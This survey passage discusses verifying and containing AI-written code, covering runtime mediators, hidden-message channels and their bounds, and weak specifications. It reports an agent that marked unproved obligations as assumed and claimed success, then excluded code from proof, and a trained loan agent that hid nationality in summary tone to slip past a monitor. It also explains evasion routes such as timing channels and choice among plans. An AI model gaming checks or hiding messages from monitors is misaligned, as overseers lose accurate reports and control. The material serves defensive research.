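Hu and colleagues write about systems code, such as file systems and drivers. Some researchers now maintain only the specification of such software and have a language model rewrite the code whenever the specification changes, partly to reduce the burden of maintenance. In *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined all 3,157 changes to the Linux file system Ext4 and found that 82.4 per cent were bug fixes or maintenance. They then had models generate a whole file system from a structured specification. They used a model to check the code against the specification and ran hundreds of regression tests on the result.

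Hu and colleagues argue that testing is enough in such projects because the author is honest and the user can undo any mistake. If the author is hostile, tests may miss a backdoor, and some effects can't be undone. *Atomix* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use tools, gives the example of a program that can refund a payment but can't unsend an email.

Hu and colleagues argue that accepting only code that carries a proof is not enough to solve this, because a proof describes the program as written, while the harm comes from the program as it runs. The proof protects the user only if its description of the hardware is complete and correct, the compiler translates the program faithfully, and the machine runs the verified version. If any of these conditions fails, the proof still passes and the user gets no warning. Hu and colleagues accept that software verified all the way down to a trusted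 model of the machine would need no mediator, but they think real hardware models are never complete.

Hu and colleagues also object that each proof covers only one version of the program, so every regenerated version needs a new proof. The mediator depends on the specification, which stays the same when the code changes, so a new version needs no new evidence and gains no new powers. They don't claim that their trusted base is smaller.

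The objection about repeated proofs is weaker now that AI systems can write them. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents develop code and proof together for key-value stores, which are simple databases spread over several machines. The agents met all seven specifications, and each took about 6.8 hours and cost $106 on average. Experts had earlier needed 9 to 12 months for one of the seven. That much time and money is reasonable for a program that changes once a month, but perhaps not for one that a model rewrites for every machine. The objection about hardware also remains, because a proof written by AI can still rest on a wrong description of the device.

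### A write to the wrong block

The main example is a device driver, a program that turns the operating system's requests into commands for a piece of hardware. A disk driver can destroy data with one wrong command. It can also make the disk read or overwrite the computer's memory directly.

In the proposed design, the driver has no access to the kernel, the disk or these memory transfers, and can communicate only with the mediator. Suppose the kernel requests a write of eight blocks of data from memory buffer B, starting at disk block 100.

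1. The mediator passes the request to the driver and keeps its own copy.
2. The driver asks which slots in the disk's command queue are free and which buffers it may use. The mediator answers and adds a token that the driver can't forge. The token ties the answer to this request and soon expires.
3. The driver proposes a command with five fields (the operation, first block, length, buffer and queue slot) and returns the token.
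4. The mediator checks that the token is still valid. It then works out the first four fields from its own copy of the request and compares them with the proposal. It also checks that the slot is free.
5. If everything matches, the mediator sends the command to the disk and reports the outcome to the kernel. The specification lists three possible outcomes: success, an error that leaves the disk unchanged, and a partial write.

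If the driver proposes block 200, the mediator refuses because the request specified block 100, and nothing reaches the disk. The mediator cancels the token whether or not it accepts the proposal, so the driver can't use one request to make two writes.

Other safeguards could miss this attack. Many computers have an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can use, but it doesn't receive block numbers, and the device is allowed to use buffer B. A monitor that checks only whether commands are safe for the disk would accept block 200 because it is a valid block. The mediator can catch the attack because it has access to the kernel's request.

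### Six conditions

Hu and colleagues give six conditions for this to work and explain them by comparing device commands with raw block writes. In the block-write case, the AI would write a file system instead of a driver, and the mediator would see only which disk blocks it changes.

**Legibility** means that the mediator can tell from a single effect which operation it belongs to. A device command includes its operation, such as WRITE, but a raw write to a directory block could be part of creating, deleting or renaming a folder, or it could be corruption.

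**Observability of the specification's inputs** means that the mediator has access to everything the specification's rules depend on. For the driver, these inputs are the request, the free slots and the permitted buffers. A mediator with access only to raw block writes couldn't enforce a rule about who may create a folder, because those writes don't include the user's identity.

**Correlatability** means that the mediator can group effects into operations and put them in order. Each device command is a complete operation, and the mediator processes commands one at a time. A file system may carry out several operations at once, and their writes arrive mixed together without labels.

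These three conditions depend on which effects the mediator sees. The other three depend on how engineers build the system around it.

**Completeness** means that every change visible outside the program goes through the mediator. If the driver shared writable memory with the kernel, it could change that memory without proposing the change to the mediator. Engineers have to remove such routes or replace them with proposals.

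**Enumerable outcomes** means that the specification lists everything an effect can return. The mediator must be able to determine what a disk error means for its records, even if it can't determine the cause.

**Explicit durability** means that saving data permanently requires a separate command. A successful write shows only that the data reached the disk, and a crash might still destroy it. The mediator can check that the driver sent a flush command afterwards and that the disk confirmed it. If permanence depends on the order of many writes, the mediator has to work out that order.

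Raw block writes fail the first three conditions. A mediator could recover the missing information only by reimplementing much of the file system, which would defeat its purpose. Hu and colleagues therefore advise placing the mediator at the level the specification describes. For a file system, this is the interface through which programs ask to create a folder or open a file. The mediator would then have to track every name and a fingerprint of every file, while a driver's mediator has to track only the pending requests, free slots and permitted buffers.

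For some small functions, checking an answer takes as much work as computing it. To confirm that a number is the largest in a list, a mediator has to go through the whole list, as it would to find the number.

### What has been built

Hu and colleagues describe their work as a position paper with "no formal semantics, mechanized proof, implementation, or measurement". They don't know how large the mediator would be, how much it would slow the driver, or how often a proposal would be out of date by the time the mediator checked it.

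*Device Driver Safety Through a Reference Validation Mechanism* (Williams, Reynolds and colleagues, 2008) describes the closest system that researchers have built and measured. It ran Linux drivers without special privileges and used a monitor to check their operations against safety rules for each device. The monitor stopped the malicious network drivers that the researchers wrote, including ones that tried to misuse direct memory access. The researchers also altered a driver's operations at random. Without the safety rules, the 31st run permanently damaged the network card, but with the rules they completed 1,200 runs.

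The monitored drivers' network throughput was comparable to an ordinary Linux driver's, but in a video-streaming test they used about 2.5 times as much processor time as unmonitored drivers in the kernel. Williams and colleagues estimated that writing the rules for a device takes one to five days. But the rules covered only safety, so a driver could still do the wrong job, and a monitor of this kind would accept block 200.

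Researchers have also built mediators for AI agents. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, which compares the lasting changes an agent's action would make with those the application approved, before making them final. For example, an approved database update might also create a notification that nobody approved. On 206 business tasks, EffectMatch blocked every incorrect change tested and let through every correct run.

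*Atomix* holds back actions such as sending an email until the whole task is ready to commit. In 500 trials where a message should not have been sent, its full version sent none of the messages it had classified in time. Two simpler mechanisms did equally well. The trials covered problems such as timeouts and failed tools, so they don't show how well holding back actions would work against a hostile author.

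*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other designs, including CaMeLoT, which checks an agent's whole plan before the agent starts. This could catch a harmful combination of steps that each look acceptable.

### What a mediator cannot guarantee

If the six conditions hold and the mediator works, only sequences of effects that the specification allows can get through. Hu and colleagues exclude availability from this guarantee, since a hostile driver can propose nothing or always choose the worst permitted option. They also exclude timing, which the driver could use as a side channel, and errors in the specification, which the mediator enforces as written.

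Some of these limits apply to any monitor. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it before it breaks a rule can enforce a policy only if every violation becomes recognisable at some definite moment. A maximum wait of five seconds meets this condition, but "nobody waits forever" does not, because however long a user has waited, the service might still arrive. Hu and colleagues accordingly suggest deadlines or a fallback for drivers that stop responding, though a deadline only detects the failure and something else has to do the driver's work.

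Schneider also showed that monitors can't exactly enforce a ban on leaking information. Whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have done with a different secret, and a monitor observes only one run. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after the program has read a file, but that also blocks harmless messages. Mediation is therefore better suited to stopping backdoors than hidden messages.

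### The proposal as a restricted format

Mediation still relies on restricting form. The kernel's request fixes four of the five fields in the driver's proposal, and the driver chooses only the queue slot. If 32 slots are free, this choice can carry at most 5 bits (log₂ 32) per write. The driver's code can have any form, but its proposals are much like the minimal answers a user might request directly from an AI system.

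The narrow format also limits what the AI can contribute. A model might improve a driver by finding a better queueing strategy for a particular disk, but trusted code handles the details of controlling the hardware. Hu and colleagues concede that it is fair to doubt whether a driver's mediator would be enough smaller than the driver to be worthwhile.

Moon and Varshney (2026) show how much the format matters in *Containment Verification*, where they verify PocketFlow, a small framework through which AI agents act. Their proof assumes the AI may choose any permitted action at any time, so it doesn't depend on the model's abilities or intentions. PocketFlow offers four kinds of action. The verified rules let an agent read files only in a given folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps.

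This guarantee is strong because the list of actions is narrow. Moon and Varshney warn that it fails if the framework also offers a general command line, since one permitted action could then do almost anything. They also assume that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world, and the guarantee does not cover whether what the agent writes is true.

The two approaches can also protect different parts of one system. Iammongkol and colleagues used an AI tool to help write both their proved parser and an unverified network driver. The proof covers the code that decides which requests to allow. The seL4 operating-system kernel isolates the driver from the rest of the system, which limits the damage the driver can do.

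### Output used where no mediator stands

Those who prefer to restrict artifacts reply that a mediator protects only where somebody has installed one. An AI system may write a library that other developers build into programs on computers its user never sees. Those programs often legitimately need access to files and the network, and the library can share that access. A bridge design might cause harm years later, and there is no program between the drawing and the finished bridge to block it. A mediator also does nothing about messages hidden in the source code.

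A sandbox around the program doesn't remove the need for a precise specification either. If a function may return any number, the sandbox will let it return the wrong one. A mediator can catch the error only if its specification determines the right number, as a specification for a proof would. The mediator can then check answers as they appear, but it has to check every one.

The mediator is also a program, and no other mediator restricts what it can do. Hu and colleagues want people to write it by hand. If users let an AI system write it instead, they need another reason to trust the code, such as a proof. Moon and Varshney took this approach with PocketFlow. They had language models write the formal specification and proofs, then checked the proofs with Dafny.

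## Does hidden content disappear or move into the choice of meaning?

Canonical forms, minimal answers and mediators all leave an AI system some choice in what it outputs. Supporters of form rules expect the remaining options to be too few to carry a useful hidden message. Critics expect the system to move hidden messages from spelling and layout to decisions that no formatter can make, such as which algorithm to use or which fact to mention first.

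Both sides can cite the function that finds the largest number in a list. Once its names and statement order are fixed, the choice of algorithm can carry only 1.6 bits, too few to encode one letter. But a program with a thousand such functions could still carry about 1,585 bits, or nearly 200 characters of text. The two sides therefore disagree about how many real choices of meaning ordinary work involves, and whether someone other than the author can make them.

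### A bound on what gets through

Tailor's work on colluding agents, a single-author preprint from February 2026, gives the critics' point a mathematical form. In this protocol, an agent's message takes effect only after a verifier has accepted it, along with its metadata, tool calls and timing. The verifier insists on one spelling for everything and on content of an agreed type. Tailor proves a limit on what the accepted messages can reveal about a secret:

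I(S; T | A, R) ≤ Σ I(S; Zₜ | Cₜ) + Σ Lₜ

I stands for information in bits, S is the secret, and T is the series of accepted messages. A is the task information the agents may use, and R is a series of public random numbers. Zₜ is the permitted content of message t, and Cₜ consists of A, R and the earlier messages. Lₜ is the leftover the operator declares for message t, meaning the bits that might escape through timing, tool use, how text divides into tokens, or effects on the outside world. In words, the total leak is at most what the permitted content carries plus the declared leftovers.

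The proof adds up the leak message by message. Each accepted message depends only on its permitted content, the leftovers and public information, and processing these cannot add information about the secret. Spelling and layout therefore add nothing to the total. The bound holds only if every message passes through the verifier and the declared leftovers are at least as large as the real ones. If timing carries three bits per message and the operator declares none, the bound may be too low by three bits per message.

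The permitted content can still carry a lot of hidden information. Tailor's second result is that if M plans are equally acceptable and the receiver can tell which one the sender chose, the choice can carry at least log₂ M bits, however rigid the format. With eight acceptable plans, that is at least three bits.

The boundary between form and meaning is also partly a matter of judgement. In one of Tailor's examples, each message names a tool, a priority and a decision. Sorting the fields removes any signal in their order, and a list of approved tool names removes any signal in the choice between synonyms. The example treats "report" and "notify" as synonyms, but in some organizations they would be different actions, and merging them would take away a choice the agent needs.

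### Breaking ties by lottery

The M plans carry log₂ M bits only if the sender chooses among them. In Tailor's protocol, the choice depends instead on a public source of random numbers that neither agent controls. A fixed procedure computes the permitted content from the task information and the latest random number, and a second one turns the content into text. The sender must then prove, for example cryptographically, that it followed both procedures. Because the sender doesn't choose the plan, the plan reveals nothing about the sender's secret.

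The sender must not be able to draw again. If it could repeat the lottery, it would need only eight draws on average to get its preferred plan out of eight. The protocol prevents this by tying each random number to the public source and the messages already accepted.

Somebody also has to list the plans, which is harder for code than for short messages. Suppose nine algorithms would work, and the user, who knows none of them, asks the AI system to submit three for the lottery. The system and a reader could have divided the nine into three groups of three beforehand. By submitting one of these groups, the system sends log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, whichever algorithm the lottery picks. That is half of the 3.2 bits it could have sent by choosing the algorithm itself. The lottery removes the whole channel only if the list comes from the task or from someone the user trusts.

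A lottery also treats all acceptable plans as equally good. A user who asks an AI system for help often wants the best plan, and a random draw discards the system's judgement about which one that is. The draw doesn't screen out backdoors either. If the plans are the three correct algorithms for finding the largest number and the one that fails on a particular list of numbers, the lottery picks the faulty one a quarter of the time.

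### Tailor's measurements

Tailor trained programs called decoders to guess the secret from the accepted messages. A decoder's advantage is how much more often it is right than someone who always guesses the most common secret. In tightly controlled runs that enforced all the protocol's rules, the decoders had no advantage. The estimated leak was at most 0.06 bits, and the usefulness score never fell below 0.886 out of 1.

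Runs with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave a more mixed picture.

| Task | Decoder's advantage (percentage points) | Exactly correct results | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 2.4 | 92.0% | 0.90 |
| Group decisions | 3.6 | 98.2% | 0.92 |
| Using tools | 13.1 | 60.1% | 0.70 |
| Planning | 34.5 | 67.0% | 0.72 |
| Negotiating | 34.5 | 84.2% | 0.92 |

Planning and negotiating leaked the most. This fits the critics' prediction, since both can be done in many acceptable ways. Tailor likewise attributes the weak results in planning and tool use to the number of choices they involve.

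A comparison of simpler safeguards gives more support to form rules. With unrestricted messages, the decoders had an average advantage of 31.5 points. Having a model paraphrase the messages reduced this only to 24.1, but requiring a fixed set of fields and values reduced it to zero and raised average usefulness from 0.71 to 0.90. Zero advantage means that these decoders failed, but a better one might succeed. Tailor therefore treats such measurements as evidence and relies on the theorem for any guarantee.

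Simulated colluders that adapted their strategy to the protocol also stayed below the leakage limits Tailor had set in advance. Tailor limits its claims about the measured results to the models, tasks and attackers in the study.

The full protocol, which requires a proof for every message, had a median delay of 27.5 seconds per message, almost all of it spent producing the proof. Proving only one message in six cut the median delay for the other five to about a third of a millisecond. But an author that can predict which messages will need a proof can break the lottery's rules in the others.

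### The loan summaries

A model can learn to move information from words into emphasis without being told to. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash process invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten text. Another copy of the model penalised any reference to nationality in that text, even an indirect one. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

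The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and let the reward for the final decision also shape the rewriting step. The agent learned to score higher than it could have without using nationality, yet its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, and the agent's score fell sharply.

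The agent had encoded each applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised a very low ratio of debt to income. For an English teacher with the same figures, it warned that she had very little disposable income. Neither summary mentioned nationality, but the second step had learned to accept the first applicant and reject the other.

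The penalty probably didn't cause the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still conveyed nationality only through tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The experiment is good evidence that two steps of one system can develop a shared code during ordinary training. It is weaker evidence against form rules, because the monitor checked only for a forbidden subject, so the agent could word everything else freely. If ordinary software had copied the income, expenses and other permitted facts into a table, the agent could not have adjusted the tone.

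Farquhar and colleagues propose a different remedy, a training method called MONA that rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful it looks to an overseer. The rewriting step is then not rewarded for helping the later decision, and agents trained this way did not signal nationality. They scored about as well as is possible without signalling. The signalling returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with the later decisions of a frozen copy of the model. MONA removes a reason to signal but leaves just as much room for a signal, so it offers little protection against a model that already has hidden aims.

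### Repeating the model's own draw

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one at random using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use the seed to stop a hacked server from smuggling out a model's weights (the numbers that define it) in ordinary replies. They fix the seed, repeat the calculation on a separate trusted machine, and flag tokens that the model would have been unlikely to produce from that seed. Small rounding differences between machines occasionally change a token without any tampering, so an attacker still has a little room to hide data.

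In a test on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, an attacker could send less than 0.5 per cent of the information they could otherwise have sent. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a busy server would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

This is a large reduction, but the method assumes that the model is honest and somebody has tampered with the server. Rinberg and colleagues say that it offers no defence against a model whose intended behaviour is to reveal its weights. The loan agent would also have passed the check, because its warning about disposable income was what the trained model tended to write, and a trusted machine would have reproduced it. Fixing the seed removes the choices that the server could make but not the model's, which are built into the probabilities.

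### One valid output

Cryptographers have studied a problem closely related to the untrusted author, in which someone secretly replaces an encryption program. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014), in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, assume that an intelligence agency supplies the replacement. The agency wants the program to leak users' keys, but the output must still decrypt normally to avoid suspicion.

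Most encryption programs add some random bits to each message, because otherwise an eavesdropper could recognise repeated messages. Users can't tell whether the program picked these bits at random or picked them to convey part of the key. Bellare and colleagues showed that seven bits of randomness are enough to leak one bit of the key per message undetectably, even if the users know their own keys. A 128-bit key would leak in 128 messages. They call the underlying problem the "danger of choice".

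Bellare, Jaeger and Kane (2015), in *Mass-surveillance without the State*, extended the earlier attacks to every encryption scheme that uses randomness, with a replacement program that does not need to keep a record between messages. Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015), in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures*, found that a single random bit per digital signature can be enough for an attack if an observer can work out the bit from the signature.

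The defence is to leave the program only one valid output. An encryption scheme has unique ciphertexts if the receiver's software would accept at most one ciphertext for each message, key and position in the conversation. The replacement program must produce output that decrypts correctly, so it must send what the honest program would have sent. The 2014 paper proves that the agency then has zero advantage in telling the two programs apart, let alone in recovering a key. The sender and receiver keep track of their position in the conversation to hide repeated messages without randomness.

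Even if the honest program is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, a replacement program could choose among other outputs if the receiver would accept them. The same applies to AI-written code if the checker would accept several programs, even if an honest author would always write the same one.

The proof also requires that the replacement program's output decrypt correctly for every possible message. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, found that even slightly weakening this condition undermines the result. Ateniese and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a signing program that works normally except on one secret message, for which it outputs the signing key. That message acts as a backdoor trigger that users would almost certainly never try by chance.

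Ateniese and colleagues prove that signature schemes with only one valid signature per message resist any replacement program that signs every message validly. The attacker's advantage is at most the number of signatures it obtains times the sum of three small error probabilities. If these add up to one in a trillion and the attacker obtains a million signatures, its advantage is at most one in a million. If the program can fail to produce valid signatures for a small fraction of messages, no scheme with a large enough range of messages is safe from an attacker who can choose which messages are signed. Unique signatures still protect users against such programs when the messages are random.

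A trusted program can instead check each signature on its way out. Ateniese and colleagues use such a program, called a "reverse firewall", to verify every signature and replace it with one drawn at random from all the valid signatures for that message. This works only for signature schemes that allow such a replacement. Ateniese and colleagues also prove that the firewall must shut down permanently at the first invalid signature. Otherwise the signing program could leak the key one bit at a time by controlling when it fails.

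For code, the unambiguity constraint has much the same effect on what a program returns, but not on the program's text. No firewall can pick at random from all the acceptable programs, because nobody can list them. The user can compile the text in private and show outsiders only the program's output, but that doesn't help when others need the code itself.

### Timing and performance

Even a program with only one valid output can convey hidden information through when it delivers that output. Bellare and colleagues exclude timing from their proof and point out that a replacement program could vary when it sends its output. If an observer can distinguish 16 running times, each run can reveal four bits, even though the output itself reveals nothing.

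Tailor lists timing among the leftovers that an operator has to declare. Tailor suggests reducing the timing channel by accepting messages only in set time windows, but warns that the system may respond more slowly when many messages arrive at once. Releasing every answer at a fixed time, as with minimal answers, removes the channel if the program always finishes by then, but every answer takes as long as the slowest one allowed. A deadline long enough for both models' verified Sudoku solvers would remove nearly all of the faster solver's speed advantage.

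Djinnlang's designers plan to support an upper limit on running time, but this does little to prevent hidden messages, since the program's author can still choose any running time below the limit. Memory use and power consumption can also carry messages to anyone able to measure them. The user may find it easier to keep outsiders from measuring these things than to specify exactly how fast the program should run.

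### A test on real code

Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by measuring, on real coding tasks, how many hidden bits an author can get through before and after each restriction. Rinberg and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but it concerns replies from an honest model on a hacked server. Tailor's experiments used short messages between agents, and watermark studies mostly test authors that don't know which edits to expect.

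Rinberg and colleagues note that if nobody alters a text, a hidden message can use almost all of the randomness in it. Watermarks designed to survive alterations carry only about one bit per 128 bits of randomness. An author that knows a normaliser's rules should be able to hide an amount between these two.

A suitable experiment would use finished tasks from real software projects, along with the developers' own tests. One model would write code that passes the tests and contains a random message, and a second model would try to recover the message. The researchers would train the two models together, first without restrictions and then again under each restriction, so that the first model could learn to move its message somewhere else. They would also record how many tasks the first model still completed.

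If supporters of form rules are right, the number of recovered bits should fall almost to zero after normalisation and stay there as programs get longer. If the critics are right, it should fall once and then grow with the number of design decisions in the program. The number recovered would be a minimum, since a better-trained pair might get more through. For tasks where researchers can count the N acceptable programs, the maximum is log₂ N bits. A small gap between the minimum and maximum would show how much room a restriction leaves, but a wide gap would leave the question open.

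## Can specifications and tests be trusted when an AI writes them?

The experiment on hidden messages would rely on tests that a project's developers had already written. Someone who asks an AI system for a new program often has no such tests, so the system writes them, or it writes the specification that its proof refers to. A user who relies on a proof or a passed test suite has to trust the specification or the tests instead of the program, and an untrusted author may have written those too. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), a benchmark in which a model turns a plain request into a specification and then writes code to match, treats the specification as a prediction that may be wrong.

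Like Djinnlang's designers, Kleppmann (2025) thinks developers could stop reading AI-written code that comes with a proof. He admits in *Prediction* that subtleties could get lost when AI agents translate between formal and natural language, but considers this "a manageable risk". That may be right for an honest agent, but an untrusted one could drop subtleties deliberately.

### Security software in SPARK

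In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes how AI agents wrote and verified a large collection of security software for him at the German company secunet. The agents worked in SPARK, the subset of Ada that supports formal analysis. A SPARK programmer can attach contracts to a function that state what must be true before and after it runs. The tool GNATprove turns these contracts into proof obligations, adds others to rule out errors such as overflow, and sends them all to automatic provers.

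The agent started from a published standard or a description in plain language. It wrote tests, then contracts, then the code with the loop invariants required for the proofs. GNATprove reported any obligation it could not prove, often with a counterexample. The agent then had to work out whether the code was wrong, a contract was missing or the prover had reached its limits. It tried the easiest repair first and reran the checks. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proofs for these modules.

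Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 and noticed no change in quality. The collection grew to 77,700 lines of code, with a proof for each of its 49,280 obligations.

| Part of the collection | Highest level proved | Lines of code | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Functional correctness for hash functions, AES and X25519; no run-time errors for the rest | 33,100 | 34,820 |
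| Certificate authority | Functional correctness for reading messages; no run-time errors for the rest | 17,300 | 2,696 |
| Secure web connections (TLS) and chat client | No run-time errors | 15,000 | 3,496 |
| VPN key exchange (IKEv2) | No run-time errors | 6,700 | 2,039 |
| Remote login (SSH) | No run-time errors | 3,800 | 1,190 |
| Hash map | Functional correctness | 1,800 | 5,039 |

The hash map, a structure for looking up stored values, accounts for a tenth of the obligations, but a person wrote its code and contracts.

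The weaker guarantee in the table, absence of run-time errors, means that the program never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses a value before setting it. A function meant to return the largest number in a non-empty list would pass at this level even if it returned the first number instead. The stronger guarantee, functional correctness, means that the program computes the results defined by a mathematical model of it, which is used only for the proof and never runs. The agents reached this level only where the mathematics was simple enough to model. They didn't reach it for any of the newer encryption and signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers, and they proved nothing about whether the protocols as a whole were secure.

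Philipp estimates that this approach needs 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate comes from FrodoKEM, one of the quantum-resistant schemes. A similar implementation and proof had taken a junior developer about six weeks, or 240 hours, while the agent needed about six hours of supervision. That is a ratio of 40, which Philipp halves to 20 to allow for reviewing and preparing the agent's instructions. He calls the comparison illustrative only. It involves one developer and one scheme, and covers only the lower level of guarantee.

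### Errors that passed every proof

Several mistakes remained even though GNATprove reported no problems. SSH derives each session key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped the second and third. The initial handshake still worked because it didn't depend on that order. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, a widely used, independently developed implementation, and the packet decrypted incorrectly. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have missed it, because both would have derived the same wrong keys and decrypted each other's packets correctly. No contract specified the order of the values, so GNATprove didn't check it.

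When packing a message into a table of numbers, the FrodoKEM code always put two bits in each number. This is right for the smallest of the scheme's parameter sets but wrong for the larger ones. The official test examples for the smallest set passed, but those for the larger sets failed and exposed the error.

The agent also cheated on a check while writing ML-KEM, another quantum-resistant scheme. When it couldn't prove some obligations, it instructed GNATprove to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp forbade this in the agent's instructions, but the agent then began to exclude code from proof altogether in many places. He couldn't ban that outright, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside SPARK. He relies on the instructions and human review to enforce the rule.

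Philipp presents these cases as errors and as gaming, where an agent passes a check without doing the work the check is meant to verify. Nothing in his account suggests a planted backdoor. Outside checks caught both faults quickly, because the swapped values broke the first encrypted packet and the packing error made the code fail published examples. A hostile author would presumably choose a trigger that appears in neither ordinary traffic nor published examples. The study is good evidence that a proof can miss serious faults when the agent writes the contracts, but it gives little indication of how often tests against other people's programs would catch a deliberate fault.

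### Is specification the bottleneck?

Proofs have become easy enough to produce that several researchers now regard specifications as the harder part. In *how to solve secure program synthesis*, von Hippel, Dougherty and colleagues call specification the first and biggest problem in producing secure software automatically. A specification may be too narrow, for instance because its writer overlooked a type of attack, or it may rest on a false assumption about the hardware. They don't expect AI to solve this even if it shares society's values, since an engineering manager and a product manager can both be decent people and disagree about a design.

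Critics of libcrux, a verified cryptographic library, found serious flaws unrelated to the properties its developers had proved. The critics' firm, Symbolic Software, counts sixteen vulnerabilities in six projects from the same developers. *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) lists wrong formal specifications among the causes, along with false proofs and bugs in unverified code around the verified parts. This is one side's account of a dispute, but it concerns the kind of software that people consider easiest to specify.

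Mike Dodds, who works on verification at the research company Galois, goes further in *Specifications Don't Exist*, arguing that for most systems nobody could write a precise and coherent specification. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels are exceptions, and they are also the famous successes of formal verification. When he asks clients for a specification, some give him two slides and others a 7,000-page prose document. If he finds that the system doesn't match the specification, they may answer that it doesn't matter or that they changed it six months ago.

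Dodds's main example is PDF, which has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. Users blame the PDF reader when a document won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty documents, and each does it slightly differently. Galois spent several years on a formal specification, but it neither matches what existing readers do nor settles what they should do. Dodds expects that if proofs were easy to produce, people would quickly verify every compiler and small kernel but would then be stuck.

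*SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs, supports the bottleneck view. The agents did no better when they wrote their own specifications first. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the share of issues resolved rose from 85.0 per cent to between 94.0 and 96.2 per cent, depending on the verification tool. Part of this gain may come from the extra information, because a correct specification describes what the fix should achieve, but the agents evidently couldn't produce that information themselves.

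A program can also be called "verified" without having a useful specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method that writes Python programs by way of Dafny. On a standard set of 164 simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Of those, 94.7 per cent contained no promise about the result, and only 1.9 per cent contained one that referred to a separately defined specification. Vempaty and colleagues don't blame the model, since the method's own example prompt contains no such promise. They also note that a promise can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition.

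Referring to a specification doesn't guarantee that the specification is good. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should find the largest number in a list. Its specification is named "MaxCorrect" but accepts any number that isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. Their own system requires every verified component to refer to a specification, but on two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Faulty translation or faulty tests could account for some of these failures.

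### Testing the specification itself

A user can check a program against a specification, but can check the specification only against their own intentions. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) states that no algorithm can guarantee that a specification matches what its user meant. He proposes testing specifications on examples instead, before anyone writes the program.

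*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the two properties to test. A specification is sound on a set of examples if it accepts every correct result, and complete if it rejects altered versions of those results. Its completeness score is the share of altered results it rejects.

One of his cases is a specification GPT-4 wrote for finding the numbers that two lists have in common. It requires every number in the result to be in both lists, and it forbids repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". If the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. The specification rejects 2, 3, 5 and 2, 2, 3, but it accepts 2 alone and the empty list because it doesn't require the result to include every common number. It scores 50 per cent because it rejects two of these four altered results. The corrected version requires a number to be in the result exactly when it is in both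 lists, and it rejects all four.

This correction does far more against backdoors than against hidden messages. The first version, like the faulty sorting specification that accepted the empty list, lets a program silently drop one particular number. If two lists have ten numbers in common, this version accepts any selection of them in any order, which allows 9,864,101 possible results, enough to hide 23.2 bits. The corrected version rules out dropped numbers but still allows any order, so the program can hide 21.8 bits in each answer.

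Mutation testing produces the altered results by changing the program instead. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) makes many small changes to a verified program, keeps the versions that Dafny still accepts, and runs them and the original on the same inputs. If two programs satisfy the specification but give different answers, the specification is weak, and anyone can confirm this by running them. To show that a specification is strong, *DafnyCert* uses Dafny to prove that it allows only one result for each input, much as Djinnlang does.

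In one example, a function calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too big. Its specification requires only that the result isn't negative. The original program returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

Silva and colleagues applied the method to 3,910 functions from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 of them, or 85 per cent, had weak specifications. Among files with a single function in the larger benchmark, 70.2 per cent of the specifications already labelled strong were weak. The functions are mostly small exercises. A weak specification isn't always a mistake, since the user may not care about the order of a result, for example, but it always leaves the author a choice that the user hasn't made.

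Specifications written by human experts have such gaps too. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified system that runs across several computers. Its specification didn't require it to carry out each request exactly once. Other researchers removed the code that filters out repeated requests, and the damaged program still passed verification. In a payment system, a gap like this could let an author charge some customers twice.

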